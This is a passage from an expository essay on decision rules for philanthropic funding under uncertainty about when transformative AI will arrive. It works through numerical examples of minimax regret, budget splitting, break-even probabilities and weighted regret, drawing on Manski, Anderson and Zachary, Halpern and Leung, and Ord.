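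Suppose option M is a fellowship that helps graduates start careers in AI policy. The fellows would still be junior if transformative AI arrived in 2030, and most would have retired if it arrived in 2070. M's payoffs are 6 for 2030 and 4 for 2070, so its regrets are 9 and 6, and A still has the smallest maximum regret, at 8. M even looks pointless on these dates, because L's payoff is the same for 2030 and higher for 2070.

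But if AI arrives in 2045, the fellows are in their forties and some run government departments. Suppose M then achieves 17, compared with 5 for A and 7 for L.

| Option | Regret, 2030 | Regret, 2045 | Regret, 2070 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| L | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| M | 9 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

M now wins. If M weren't an option, adding 2045 would not have changed the result, because L leads A by only 2 on that date. M wins outright only if its 2045 payoff is above 16. Between 14 and 16 it ties with L, and below 14 the rule picks A.

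A table with only 2030 and 2070 therefore puts projects like M at a disadvantage, and current forecasts give no reason to leave out the years between. Ord's median is 2038, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put about 40% of the probability between 2039 and 2065. Before settling the dates, the funder should ask the people behind each proposal which AI arrival date would let their project do the most good relative to the alternatives. The table should include each of those dates that is realistic.

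### How many dates settle a divided budget

So far the whole budget has gone to one option. Anderson and Zachary prove that if the funder can divide it, only a few of the listed dates determine the best division. Their Lemma 3 shows that when a planner can freely vary n quantities, under certain conditions, some set of at most n + 1 scenarios gives the same minimax answer as the full list.

With two causes, A and L, the only free quantity is A's share of the budget, because L gets the rest. So n is 1, and two dates are enough. With three causes, two shares are free, and at most three dates are needed.

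The case of two causes shows why. Suppose the division with the smallest possible largest regret gives some money to both causes. Then giving A less would raise the regret on at least one of the dates where regret is largest, and giving A more would raise it on another. Otherwise the funder could reduce the largest regret by shifting some money. Those two dates are therefore enough to fix the division. With more causes, money can be shifted in more ways, but Carathéodory's theorem in geometry shows that n + 1 dates are enough to ensure that no shift lowers the largest regret.

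The lemma has three conditions:

- **The possible divisions form a convex set.** If two divisions are allowed, so is any mixture of them.
- **Each date's regret is quasiconvex.** For any level of regret, the divisions at or below that level form a convex set, so with two causes they are one unbroken range of shares.
- **The best division is unique.** This must be true for every subset of the dates.

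The second condition holds if returns are proportional or diminishing. It can fail if a project achieves nothing until it reaches a minimum size, because the regret might then fall, rise and fall again as the project's share grows. The third condition fails if A and L have the same payoff on some date, because every division is then equally good on that date, but this causes little trouble in practice. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proves the result for one free quantity and shows that it still holds in such cases if the two dates can have several equally good answers.

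If the four dates are 2028, 2032, 2055 and 2085 and returns are proportional, only 2032 and 2085 determine the division between A and L. Whatever the division, 2032 has the largest regret of the dates on which A leads, and 2085 has the largest regret of the dates on which L leads.

The limit does not apply to all-or-nothing choices. Anderson and Zachary give an example with five scenarios and three projects that a planner can each accept or reject. With all five scenarios, a planner using minimax regret rejects every project. Removing any one scenario changes the decision, and in one case the planner accepts all three projects.

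In 2015, for example, National Grid had to recommend how much electricity generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios, made up of five major ones and 14 minor variations. Zachary found that two of the minor variations, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, fixed the minimax regret answer at 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 scenarios could have changed considerably without affecting it. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

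In that case the result was fairly safe, because giving all 19 scenarios equal probability produced almost the same answer, 48.0 gigawatts. Zachary attributes this partly to the even spacing of the scenarios and partly to their regret curves, which have nearly the same shape but are shifted by different amounts. Anderson and Zachary prove that when scenarios differ only by such shifts, the planner can safely drop any scenario that lies between the others.

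Arrival dates don't have this structure, so a funder can't drop a date just because it lies between two others. For example, M's payoff for 2045 is far higher than its payoff for either 2030 or 2070.

### Choosing the end dates

The result usually depends on a few dates, so the funder should choose the earliest and latest before estimating any payoffs. One reasonable rule is to pick a forecast and cover its middle 80%. For Ord's distribution, that range is 2029 to 2126. The rule uses probabilities only to decide which dates are realistic enough to include, which is easier than agreeing on a weight for every column.

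The forecast has to be about the same event as the table's arrival dates. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 and 2028 dates are for what AI can do, so a funder who uses them as arrival dates is assuming that the effects on the world follow almost at once. That is possible, but a funder who expects companies and governments to take several years to put the technology to use should add those years. The same goes for the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI dates, because its definition requires a capable and affordable system but not a transformed economy.

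After estimating the payoffs, the funder should find the two or three dates that determine the result and check whether the payoffs for each are believable. In the example, A's advantage in the finest table depends on 2032, when it achieves 24 units. If nobody can explain why A would do four times as much good in 2032 as in 2028, the funder should not base the grant on that column.

Current forecasts also justify a column for "not this century". Sarma and colleagues list several ways in which AI progress could stall, including technical limits, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. If transformative AI did not arrive this century, L would produce all its benefits before it arrived, so L's payoff in this column is 10, with no survival fraction.

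A's payoff is harder to estimate. If A achieves nothing without transformative AI, adding this column to the base table gives A a regret of 10, and the rule picks L. If A achieves 1 unit, the two options tie at a regret of 9, and if it achieves more, the rule picks A. Research on controlling AI could easily be worth something in a world full of weaker AI systems, so a funder shouldn't enter 0 without thinking about it.

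A's payoff also depends on the reason for the delay. If progress stopped because of technical limits, A's work on advanced systems might be wasted. If governments stopped it over safety concerns, A's research might have helped to persuade them, and its payoff could be high. A funder who considers both explanations plausible can use two columns for the same period.

This last possibility raises a problem for the whole table. Anderson and Zachary assume that the planner's decision does not change the scenarios, but some AI-focused grants aim to change them. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI development, and their forecast for 2027 assumes that neither happens. If A paid for a campaign that delayed AI from 2030 to 2045, the funder couldn't say which column the result belonged in. Labeling each column with the date AI would arrive without the grant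 solves this, because the benefit of the delay then counts toward A's payoff for 2030.

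## Dividing the budget between options

Most funders can split a budget, and in the base table splitting it can roughly halve the largest regret. Let f be A's share, with the rest going to L, and suppose returns are proportional to spending. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the grant achieves 15f + 6(1 − f), which is 9(1 − f) less than A's 15. If it arrives in 2070, the grant achieves 2f + 10(1 − f), which is 8f less than L's 10.

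Moving money towards A lowers the regret for 2030 and raises the regret for 2070. The larger of the two is as small as possible where they meet:

9(1 − f) = 8f, so f = 9/17

A gets about 53% of the budget and L gets 47%. The regret is about 4.2 on either date, compared with a largest regret of 8 for A alone and 9 for L alone. If one trustee is sure of 2030 and another is sure of 2070, each expects a loss of 4.2 units.

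### Manski's formula

For any two options, neither of which is best on every date, the same reasoning gives:

A's share = (L's largest regret) / (A's largest regret + L's largest regret)

Each option's regret is for giving that option the whole budget. A's share depends on L's regret because the funder gives A more when funding only L would be a bigger mistake.

The formula comes from Charles Manski, an economist who studies how governments should choose policies when research can't show which one is best. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) covers the choice between a familiar treatment with known results and a new one for which only the best and worst possible results are known. In one example, pupils in a school district complete 2.7 years of high school on average. With a new summer programme, that average could be anywhere from 0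 to 4. The minimax-regret choice is to enrol (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0), or 32.5%, of the pupils in the programme.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) gives the general version, in which both treatments are uncertain. The planner needs only a range for each treatment. A's payoff lies between 2 and 15 and L's between 6 and 10, so the formula again gives A 9/17 of the budget. Manski argues for splitting because it balances two possible errors, choosing A when L is better and choosing L when A is better. Funding only A rules out the second error but exposes the planner to the full loss from the first.

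Splitting can also serve as an experiment. After a year of results from the summer programme, the district in Manski's example can narrow the range and raise the programme's share to 40%. A funder who splits between A and L may learn how well each cause uses money, but not when AI will arrive.

In Manski's setting, maximin doesn't split between treatments, because both might have their worst outcomes at once. In the base table, A does worst on the date when L does best, so maximin splits the budget. It gives A 4/17 of the budget (24%), which guarantees 8.1 units on either date. The minimax-regret split guarantees only 5.8.

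Minimax regret doesn't always split when a planner has experimental evidence. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes Stoye's 2012 result for a trial whose findings may not carry over fully to the people being treated. The rule gives everyone the treatment that did better if the possible gap between the effects in the trial and in those people is small compared with the trial's sampling error, and mixes the two treatments if the gap could be large. No trial can compare a 2030 arrival with a 2070 one, so a funder choosing between A and L is much closer to the second case.

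### Why expected value goes all in

If returns are proportional to spending, a funder who maximises expected payoff puts the whole budget into one option. Each dollar moved from L to A changes the expected payoff by the same amount, so if moving the first dollar helps, so does moving the last. A gets everything if 2030 and 2070 are equally likely, and L gets everything if 2030 has a one-in-four chance. A split is as good as either option alone only at the probability where A and L tie.

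The largest regret behaves differently, because it is lowest at the share where the regrets for the two dates are equal.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, makes the same point with a donor who has $200 for two charities. Each $100 does one or two units of good, depending on how effective the charity turns out to be. To maximize expected value, the donor should give everything to the charity more likely to do two units. Splitting could be better if the first dollars did more good than later ones, or if one charity's work affected the other's.

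Buchak argues that it can also be rational to split a budget to avoid risk, which means giving a chance of doing better less weight than its probability. The case is strongest when one charity succeeds only if the other fails, as is roughly true of A and L. In one of Buchak's illustrations, a 0.4 chance of doing better gets a weight of 0.16, its square. At even odds, squaring the probabilities would give A 24% of the budget, the same split as maximin.

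For a funder who trusts a probability estimate, splitting the budget lowers the expected payoff. At even odds, the 53:47 split has an expected payoff of 8.3, against 8.5 for A alone. With a one-in-four chance of early arrival, it has 7.0, against 9 for L alone. A funder confident in the one-in-four estimate would give up two units of expected good to reduce the largest regret from 9 to 4.2.

### The menu and the unit of loss

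Earlier, adding the patient fund P to the menu switched the whole grant from A to L. When the grant can be split, adding P moves only 12% of the budget from A to L. With P's 12 as the benchmark for 2070, giving A a share f and L the rest produces regrets of 9(1 − f) in 2030 and 2 + 8f in 2070. These are equal at f = 7/17, where the largest regret is 5.3. A's share therefore falls from 53% to 41%, and P still gets nothing.

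The crash programme Q has a more surprising effect.

| Menu | A | L | P | Q | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, L | 53% | 47% | – | – | 4.2 |
| A, L, P | 41% | 59% | 0% | – | 5.3 |
| A, L, Q | 0% | 45% | – | 55% | 5.5 |
| A, L, P, Q | 0% | 55% | 0% | 45% | 6.5 |

A won on both menus that included Q when the grant had to go to one option, but it gets nothing on either when the grant can be divided. A budget of 75% Q and 25% L achieves 15 units in 2030, the same as A, and 2.5 in 2070, compared with A's 2. A was useful mainly as a compromise, and the funder can now make a better one by combining the two extremes. The total share for AI work changes much less, staying between 41% and 55% on all four menus.

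Dividing the budget also makes it riskier for L's supporters to exaggerate P's benefits. Each extra unit of benefit they claim for P in 2070 moves about 6% of the budget from A to L. But if they claim more than about 15.3 units, a mixture of 40% A and 60% P matches L in 2030 and beats it in 2070, so L gets nothing. They could claim up to 25 units when the whole grant went to one option.

Dividing the budget also makes the choice between welfare regret and resource regret matter less. L's largest resource regret is $60 million and A's is $80 million, so the formula gives A 60/140 of the budget, or 43%, compared with 53% under welfare regret. Trustees who disagree about the unit of loss now have to choose between those two shares instead of between A and L.

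### Diminishing returns

Large grants often do less good per dollar as they grow, because the best projects get their money first. Suppose each payoff rises with the square root of spending, and the whole budget still achieves the base table's figures. Half the budget then achieves about 71% of the good. The payoff of a split in 2030 is:

15√f + 6√(1 − f)

With these returns, the best choice in hindsight is a split. Even a funder who knew that AI would arrive in 2030 would give L some money, because L's first few million dollars would do more good than A's last few. For 2030, the best share for A is 15²/(15² + 6²), or 86%, and the payoff is √(15² + 6²), or about 16.2. For 2070, the best share for A is 4% and the payoff is about 10.2. These two payoffs are the benchmarks for calculating regret. Keeping the old benchmark of 15 for 2030 would give some splits negative regret.

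| A's share | Regret, 2030 | Regret, 2070 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 86% | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 47% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4% | 7.3 | 0 | 7.3 |
| 0% | 10.2 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

The minimax-regret share for A is about 47%, with a largest regret of about 1.5. Manski's simple formula no longer works because it assumes that regret changes linearly as money moves between the options. Applying it to the regrets of 8.2 and 10.2 would give A 55% of the budget, with a largest regret of 2.0. An even split does better, with a largest regret of 1.7, and requires no calculation.

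Maximizing expected value also means splitting the budget here. A gets 53% if early and late arrival are equally likely, and 25% if the chance of early arrival is one in four. The probabilities still affect the split, but getting them wrong no longer means putting the whole budget into the wrong option.

The square root is a convenient assumption, but it tends to overstate what small grants achieve. It makes the first dollar given to any option extremely productive, so nearly every option gets something. If P is included, the shares become about 42% for A, 37% for L and 21% for P, which got nothing under proportional returns. Real programmes often have start-up costs, so their first dollars may achieve very little.

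### One funder among many

The funder's $100 million may be a small part of what everyone spends on these causes. If the aim is for the world to do well whether transformative AI arrives around 2030 or 2070, the division of total spending matters more than how one funder divides its budget. Buchak considers a risk-avoidant donor who expects everyone else to favour one charity heavily. That donor should give everything to the other charity, to hedge the donors' combined bet.

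Ordinary regret doesn't lead to this advice. If returns are proportional, other people's grants cancel out, so the rule assigns 53% to A even if everyone else has given only to A.

A funder could instead compare the combined result with the best use of everyone's money. Suppose others have given $600 million to A and $300 million to L. The target for A is $529 million, or 53% of the full $1 billion. A already has more than that, so the funder should give all of its $100 million to L. But the funder doesn't control most of this money, and Hayashi's defence of regret covers only the options that a funder has.

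Counting the other grants in the payoffs avoids this difficulty. If the square-root returns apply to each cause's total funding, the next $100 million does relatively less good in A, where others have already spent more. The rule then gives A 37% of the grant. This approach requires an estimate of how quickly returns fall across a whole field, but it compares only choices the funder can make.

Donors who each hedge their own results can also do worse as a group. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, imagine two donors who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. Each risky project saves four lives or none, and if both donors choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Donors who want to be fairly sure of making a difference themselves will both choose safe projects.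 Together they will save four lives, but they would have saved as many without the harm if both had chosen risky projects.

Something similar can happen with A and L. Suppose two funders each have $100 million, and supporting a second cause reduces the good a funder does by one unit because its staff have to learn another field. Each funder still prefers to split its budget, since that gives a largest regret of 5.2 instead of 8. Together they achieve 19.5 units if transformative AI arrives in 2030, or 9.5 if it arrives in 2070. If one had funded only A and the other only L, they would have achieved 21 or 12, which is more in both cases. Funders who can coordinate should therefore consider specialising.

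In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) rejects risk aversion in choices that affect other people's welfare. Snowden accepts that there can be other reasons to split, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply more to large grantmaking institutions than to typical individual donors. Diminishing returns, for example, matter more to large institutions because $100 million might exhaust a small field's best projects, while a gift of $1,000 will rarely change how much good the next dollar does.

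### Ord's portfolio over dates

In a Forethought essay, Ord makes a related argument about dividing work between arrival dates. He uses Kokotajlo's forecast of a 28% chance that AI will match top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Planning only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

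Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then. But Ord suspects that people already working on the AI transition may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though nobody has a clear view of everything they do. Their combined portfolio should include projects that take five or more years to produce results.

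The case for slow projects is that some grow very large. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so on Ord's forecast it keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

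In preparing for late arrival, a funder has good reason to postpone detailed plans for the 2040s, because that work can start in 2035 if AI hasn't arrived by then, whereas urgent work has to happen now. There is much less reason to postpone building a research field or a movement, because a funder can't make up for lost years of growth by spending more at the end.

Ord's argument is about the mix of AI work, so it matters most to a funder who supports only AI work. Moving some of A's money into training, which changed its payoffs to 13 and 4, reduced its largest regret from 8 to 6. A funder who can also support L gains much less, because L already does well if AI arrives late. If the original A is still available, the best split between the new version and L has a largest regret of 4.15, compared with 4.24 before.

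### When a split isn't possible

Some projects achieve nothing below a certain size. If A needs at least $60 million, the funder can give it exactly that, and the largest regret is 4.8, still much lower than 8. If L also needs $60 million, the budget can't cover both, and the funder must again choose one. Two funders with $100 million each could support both causes by pooling their money or by each funding one.

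A funder who has to choose one option could pick at random, with a 9/17 chance of picking A. The average regret is then 4.2 for either date, the same as for a split. But a split guarantees that figure, while a random pick puts all the money in one cause and could lead to a regret of 8 or 9.

Other choices can't be divided because everyone shares the result. Manski's example is climate policy. A government can set different emission rules for different firms, but every firm faces the same climate. Similarly, countries can't test an international pause in AI development on half the world.

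Someone choosing between a career in A and one in L usually has to pick one, while a group of a hundred people could send 53 to A and 47 to L. Manski imagines a similar case, in which a fatal disease has two possible treatments. Only one works, nobody knows which, and taking both is deadly. A health agency can give each treatment to half the population and be certain of saving half, but each patient can take only one.

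80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that people in such a community think about how everyone would best be distributed across the available jobs, then move the actual distribution closer to that. This means paying attention to comparative advantage. Someone who already works at a leading AI company can help straight away if AI arrives in 2030, while a school student will probably have more influence if it arrives decades later. The two can reasonably choose different work even if they agree about the arrival date.

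## Using forecasts of the arrival date

Minimax regret doesn't take into account how likely each date is. A funder with a forecast can instead pick the option with the highest expected payoff. To choose between A and L, the funder only needs to judge whether the probability of early arrival is above or below about 47%.

### Break-even probabilities

Let p be the probability that transformative AI arrives in 2030, which leaves 1 − p for 2070. A's expected payoff is 15p + 2(1 − p), and L's is 6p + 10(1 − p). A leads by 9 units on the early date and L leads by 8 on the late one, so the two are equal when:

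9p = 8(1 − p), so p = 8/17

This is the break-even probability, about 47%. Above it A has the higher expected payoff, and below it L does.

For any two options that are each best on one date, the break-even probability is A's largest regret divided by the sum of both options' largest regrets. Manski's formula for dividing a budget sets A's share at L's largest regret divided by the same sum, so A's share and the break-even probability always add up to one. Here A's share is 53% and the break-even probability is 47%.

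With the patient fund P on the menu, there are two thresholds.

| Chance of 2030 | A | L | P | Better of A and L | Best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 9.6 | 10.8 | L | P |
| 25% | 5.3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | L | L and P tie |
| 40% | 7.2 | 8.4 | 7.2 | L | L |
| 47% | 8.1 | 8.1 | 6.4 | Tie | A and L tie |
| 60% | 9.8 | 7.6 | 4.8 | A | A |

P is best at probabilities below 25%, L between 25% and 47%, and A above 47%. Adding P as an option can move the grant to P, but it never changes which of A and L ranks higher. Under minimax regret, however, adding P moved the grant from A to L.

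The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If AI work alone did ten times as much good in 2030, A would lead by 144 units on that date and the break-even probability would fall to about 5%. A funder who accepts those stakes would need to be more than about 95% confident of late arrival before choosing L.

The break-even probability also depends on the unit of loss. In resources, L's expected regret is $60 million × p and A's is $80 million × (1 − p), which are equal when p is 57%. Minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected payoff only when the funder measures regret in welfare.

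### Where current forecasts put the probability

Current forecasts fall on both sides of the 47% threshold, partly because they are about different events. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a range that includes the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which favours L, or P if it is available.

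Ord's forecast in the Forethought essay is for transformative AI itself, with about a 20% chance of arrival within five years and 50% by 2038. The choice between A and L still depends on which years the funder includes in the 2030 column. L beats A if the column covers only the next five years, but A beats L if it covers all the years up to 2038.

Forecasts of what AI can do also need to allow for a delay before it has transformative effects. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never worked. It might need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job, because some lessons can only be learned by living through events such as recessions. If AI surpassed the top experts in 2028, its transformative effects could come in 2030 or in the late 2040s.

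Dates between the two columns also matter. In the earlier fellowship example, A had a payoff of 5 for 2045 and L had 7, so L led by only 2. If 2030 and 2045 were the only possible arrival dates, A would need only an 18% chance of 2030 to have the higher expected payoff. If the probability not on 2030 were split equally between 2045 and 2070, A would need 36%. In a table with only two dates, every later arrival counts as one where A does very badly, which can make the case for A look weaker than it is.

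### Halpern's objection to a single probability

A funder with several conflicting forecasts could set p to their average. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected to this kind of averaging when he reviewed a report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimated the chance of AGI by 2036. It defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, around the time AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much labour and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

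One way to turn this into a forecast is to count each year without AGI as a failed attempt. A rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(N + 2) after N failures. With 64 failures by the end of 2020, this gives a 20% chance of AGI in the following 16 years. Davidson rejected that figure because the rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. Starting from 1 in 300 instead gives 4%. Measuring attempts by researchers' labour gives 8%, and measuring them by computing power gives 15%. Davidson took a weighted average of these approaches, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got about 8%. Other plausible inputs gave results between 1% and 18%.

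Halpern thought this was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but he objected to the aim of producing one. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias both give heads a probability of one half, although the first person has far better grounds for the figure. Averaging several estimates into one number hides this difference.

Halpern also suspected that the model left out possibilities, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from building AGI first. Ten clever people would probably think of many more. He asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on the ranges in the report.

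Halpern thought the report's biggest gap was that it didn't discuss decisions. He didn't find the probability of AGI by 2036 very interesting in itself. People need it to decide what to do, and the right rule for deciding is much less clear when they have a set of probabilities instead of one. He preferred weighted regret, a rule he had developed with Samantha Leung.

Davidson agreed that averaging is appropriate only for someone who plans to maximise expected utility. He had wanted to start with the simplest and most standard analysis. Comparing decision rules would have been a much more ambitious project, because it would have required a list of possible actions and their payoffs for different arrival dates. But he did offer a small example.

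| Choice | Payoff if AGI is near | Payoff if AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in safety research | 3 | 0 |
| Not investing | 1 | 1 |

Suppose there are five equally weighted views about AGI, one that it is near and four that it is far away. Investing then has an expected payoff of 0.6 and not investing has a payoff of 1, so expected value favours not investing. Regret favours investing, because not investing has a regret of 2 if AGI is near, while investing has a regret of at most 1 on any view. Davidson concluded that regret may favour preparing for AGI more readily than expected value does when one reasonable view makes preparation very important.

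Investing has an expected payoff of 3p, where p is the chance that AGI is near, so the two rules disagree here only while p is below one third. If one more of the five views were "near", p would be 40% and both rules would favour investing.

The disagreement also requires at least one high estimate of the probability of early AGI. If "near" means by 2036, the estimates in Davidson's summary range from about 1% to 28%, with the highest coming from the most aggressive combination of inputs. Across that range, the expected regret of not investing is never above 0.56, while the expected regret of investing reaches 0.99. Regret would therefore have favoured not investing, as would expected value. For regret to favour investing, at least one estimate would have to be about 50%. None of the estimates in Davidson's summary were that high, but some forecasters now give such figures for similar events.

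### Weighted regret

Halpern and Leung propose a rule that, in its simplest form, gives each date a weight, with the largest weight set to 1. The funder multiplies each regret by the weight of its date and picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. If all the weights are 1, the rule is ordinary minimax regret.

| Weight, 2030 | Weight, 2070 | Menu | A | L | P | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
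| 1 | 1 | A, L | 8 | 9 | – | A |
| 1 | 1 | A, L, P | 10 | 9 | 15 | L |
| 1 | 0.5 | A, L | 4 | 9 | – | A |
| 1 | 0.5 | A, L, P | 5 | 9 | 15 | A |
| 0.5 | 1 | A, L | 8 | 4.5 | – | L |
| 0.5 | 1 | A, L, P | 10 | 4.5 | 7.5 | L |

With weights of 1 for 2030 and 0.5 for 2070, A wins whether or not P is on the menu. With the weights reversed, L wins in both cases. The rule's choice can still depend on the menu, but in this example adding P moves the grant from A to L only if the smaller weight is above about 0.9. A funder who leans even moderately towards one date therefore need not worry that adding P will change the choice between A and L. P wins the grant if the weight for 2030 is below about 0.13.

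When A and L are the only options, the weights work exactly like odds. For example, weights of 1 and 0.5 lead to the same choice as a two-thirds chance of early arrival. With a third option, the weights and the corresponding probabilities can lead to different choices.

In the full version of the rule, the funder assigns weights to forecasts instead of dates. The funder works out each option's expected regret under each forecast, multiplies it by that forecast's weight, and chooses the option whose worst result is smallest. Suppose p is 20% under one forecast and 65% under another. A's expected regrets are then 6.4 and 2.8, and L's are 1.8 and 5.9. With equal weights of 1, the funder chooses L, because 5.9 is less than 6.4. If the funder trusts the first forecast less and gives it a weight of 0.5, A's worst result falls to 3.2 while L's stays at 5.9, so the funder chooses A.

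The rule ignores how many people hold a view. If new information makes two forecasts identical, Halpern and Leung keep the larger of their weights instead of adding them. That is why the lone view could prevail in Davidson's example. If the funder treated the four matching views as one view with a weight of 1, and gave the lone view a weight of 0.25, the weighted regret would be 0.5 for not investing and 1 for investing, so the funder wouldn't invest. Ignoring the number of forecasters makes sense if all four relied on the same data, but it discards evidence if they reached the same view independently.

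Weights can also change as evidence comes in. Halpern and Leung's delivery robot starts with equal weights on two hypotheses, that one of its 1,000 cupcakes is broken and that ten are, so it opens the box to check. Then a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are fine. The report has a 90% chance of being true if one cupcake is broken, and about a 35% chance if ten are. The weight on ten broken cupcakes therefore falls to 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39. Carrying on now has a weighted regret of about 3,900, less than the 4,999 for checking, so the robot carries on. Without weights, the robot couldn't learn anything from the report, because each hypothesis would still give its own number of broken cupcakes a probability of 1.

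With enough observations, the weights settle on the best forecast and the rule becomes expected-value maximisation. Halpern emphasised this convergence in his review, but it may not help much with AI. Halpern and Leung say that updating the weights is appropriate only if the process behind the observations is stable, like repeated tosses of the same coin. Investment, methods and policy in AI change every year. Even in Davidson's simple model, which assumes a stable process, one starting point gave a probability of 20% and another gave 4% after 64 years of evidence.

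Some funders will find weights as hard to agree on as probabilities. Anderson and Zachary describe a less demanding approach, in which the planner only sets limits on the probabilities, for example by ruling that an extreme scenario is no more likely than the central scenario it is based on. Here, the trustees can decide the grant if they agree only on how to rank the two dates by likelihood. If they agree that 2070 is at least as likely as 2030, then p is at most 50%, so L's expected regret is at most 4.5, while A's could be as high as 8, and they choose L. If they agree that 2030 is at least as likely as 2070, A's expected regret is at most 4 and L's could be as high as 9, so they choose A.

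### A choice that no probabilities support

When A and L are the only options, choosing by minimax regret always gives the same result as choosing by expected value at even odds. Anderson and Zachary use a table of three options to show that treating all scenarios equally is different from giving them equal probabilities, contrary to what some people infer from the two-option case. The entries are costs, which are also regrets because the lowest cost in each scenario is zero.

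| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| V | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| W | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret selects U, but at least one of V and W has a lower expected cost than U, whatever probabilities the planner assigns to the scenarios. For U to have a lower expected cost than W, scenario 1 must have a probability of at least 75%. V's expected cost is then at most 1.25, because V has no cost in scenario 1, while U's is at least 3.75.

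The same thing happens in the running example when the crash programme Q is on the menu. Q's payoffs are 18 and 0, so it has a higher expected payoff than A whenever p is above 40%, and L does whenever p is below 47%. At least one of them therefore has a higher expected payoff than A at every possible value of p, yet A is the minimax regret choice from this menu.

How much this matters depends on whether the funder can divide the money. Splitting it equally between V and W would cost 2.5, 2.5 and 1 in the three scenarios, which is less than U costs in each. A mixture of Q and L likewise does at least as well as A on both dates. A funder who can mix options would therefore never choose U, or choose A when Q and L are also available. Anderson and Zachary cite a theorem by Shapiro and Kleywegt that some set of probabilities supports the minimax choice when the planner can choose any mixture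 and costs are convex. For the 53:47 split between A and L, the supporting probability is 47%.

If the funder can't divide the grant, choosing A limits the regret to 8 units, compared with 12 for L and 10 for Q. Choosing A sacrifices some expected value, but the loss can be as little as 0.3 units, when p is around 45%. A trustee could reasonably accept that loss for the sake of a compromise, but no value of p makes A the best option in expectation.

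### Is it reasonable to ignore probabilities?

The most direct objection to minimax regret is that it ignores what the funder knows about the likely arrival date. It picks A over L even if the chance of early arrival is only 10%.

Halpern and Leung reply that having no idea which hypothesis is true is very different from believing the hypotheses are equally likely. At exactly even odds, their robot maximises expected payoff by checking the box. If the chance of one broken cake rises to 51%, the robot should carry on, and if the chance of ten rises to 51%, it should go back. They ask what would make any of these choices right when nobody can estimate the odds that precisely.

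This shows that a small change in p can reverse the best choice, but when it does, the wrong choice often lowers the expected payoff only slightly. The gap between the expected payoffs of A and L is 17p − 8. If the true probability is 45% and the funder picks A, the expected payoff is about a third of a unit lower than with L. At 25% it is 3.75 units lower, but a funder would have to misjudge the odds badly to pick A. Uncertainty about p is a serious problem only when the credible values lie far apart, on both sides of the threshold.

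A second objection is that the rule considers only worst cases. It can lead a funder to give up a large and likely gain to avoid a slightly bigger loss on an arrival date that will almost certainly not happen. The usual reply is that the funder should leave implausible dates out of the table, but deciding which dates are implausible also requires a judgement about probability. Climate researchers partly address this problem by using shared scenarios that many experts drew up together. This makes it harder for one planner to pick convenient scenarios, although the experts may still have chosen badly.

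A more modest rule uses probabilities only to reject options. The funder drops an option if a single other option has a higher expected payoff at every credible value of p. If the credible range is 30% to 60%, the funder drops P, because L beats it throughout that range. The rule is hard to dispute, but it leaves the trustees to choose between A and L.

Expected value need not neglect early arrival, although some people support minimax regret because they fear that it will. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord imagines a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town can't build defences against lava within a year, so it needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the defences, in case it has time to finish them. Ord argues that uncertainty obliges planners to prepare for every date that experts find credible.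 Expected value does this by weighting each date by its probability and stakes, so a 20% chance of early arrival can decide a grant if the stakes are high enough.

Minimax regret also has a psychological defence. According to Anderson and Zachary, some people will accept a lower expected return to avoid discovering that another choice would have been better. The rule may therefore resemble the way people naturally decide when they have little information. Trustees may therefore like it, but that is a poor reason to use it, because their peace of mind does not help the people a grant is meant to benefit.

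### When each rule is defensible

Expected value is the better rule when every credible value of p lies on the same side of the break-even probability. If the trustees' estimates of p range from 10% to 35%, they should all prefer L to A, even though they disagree about the date. Minimax regret would pick A only because it ignores their shared belief that p is no higher than 35%.

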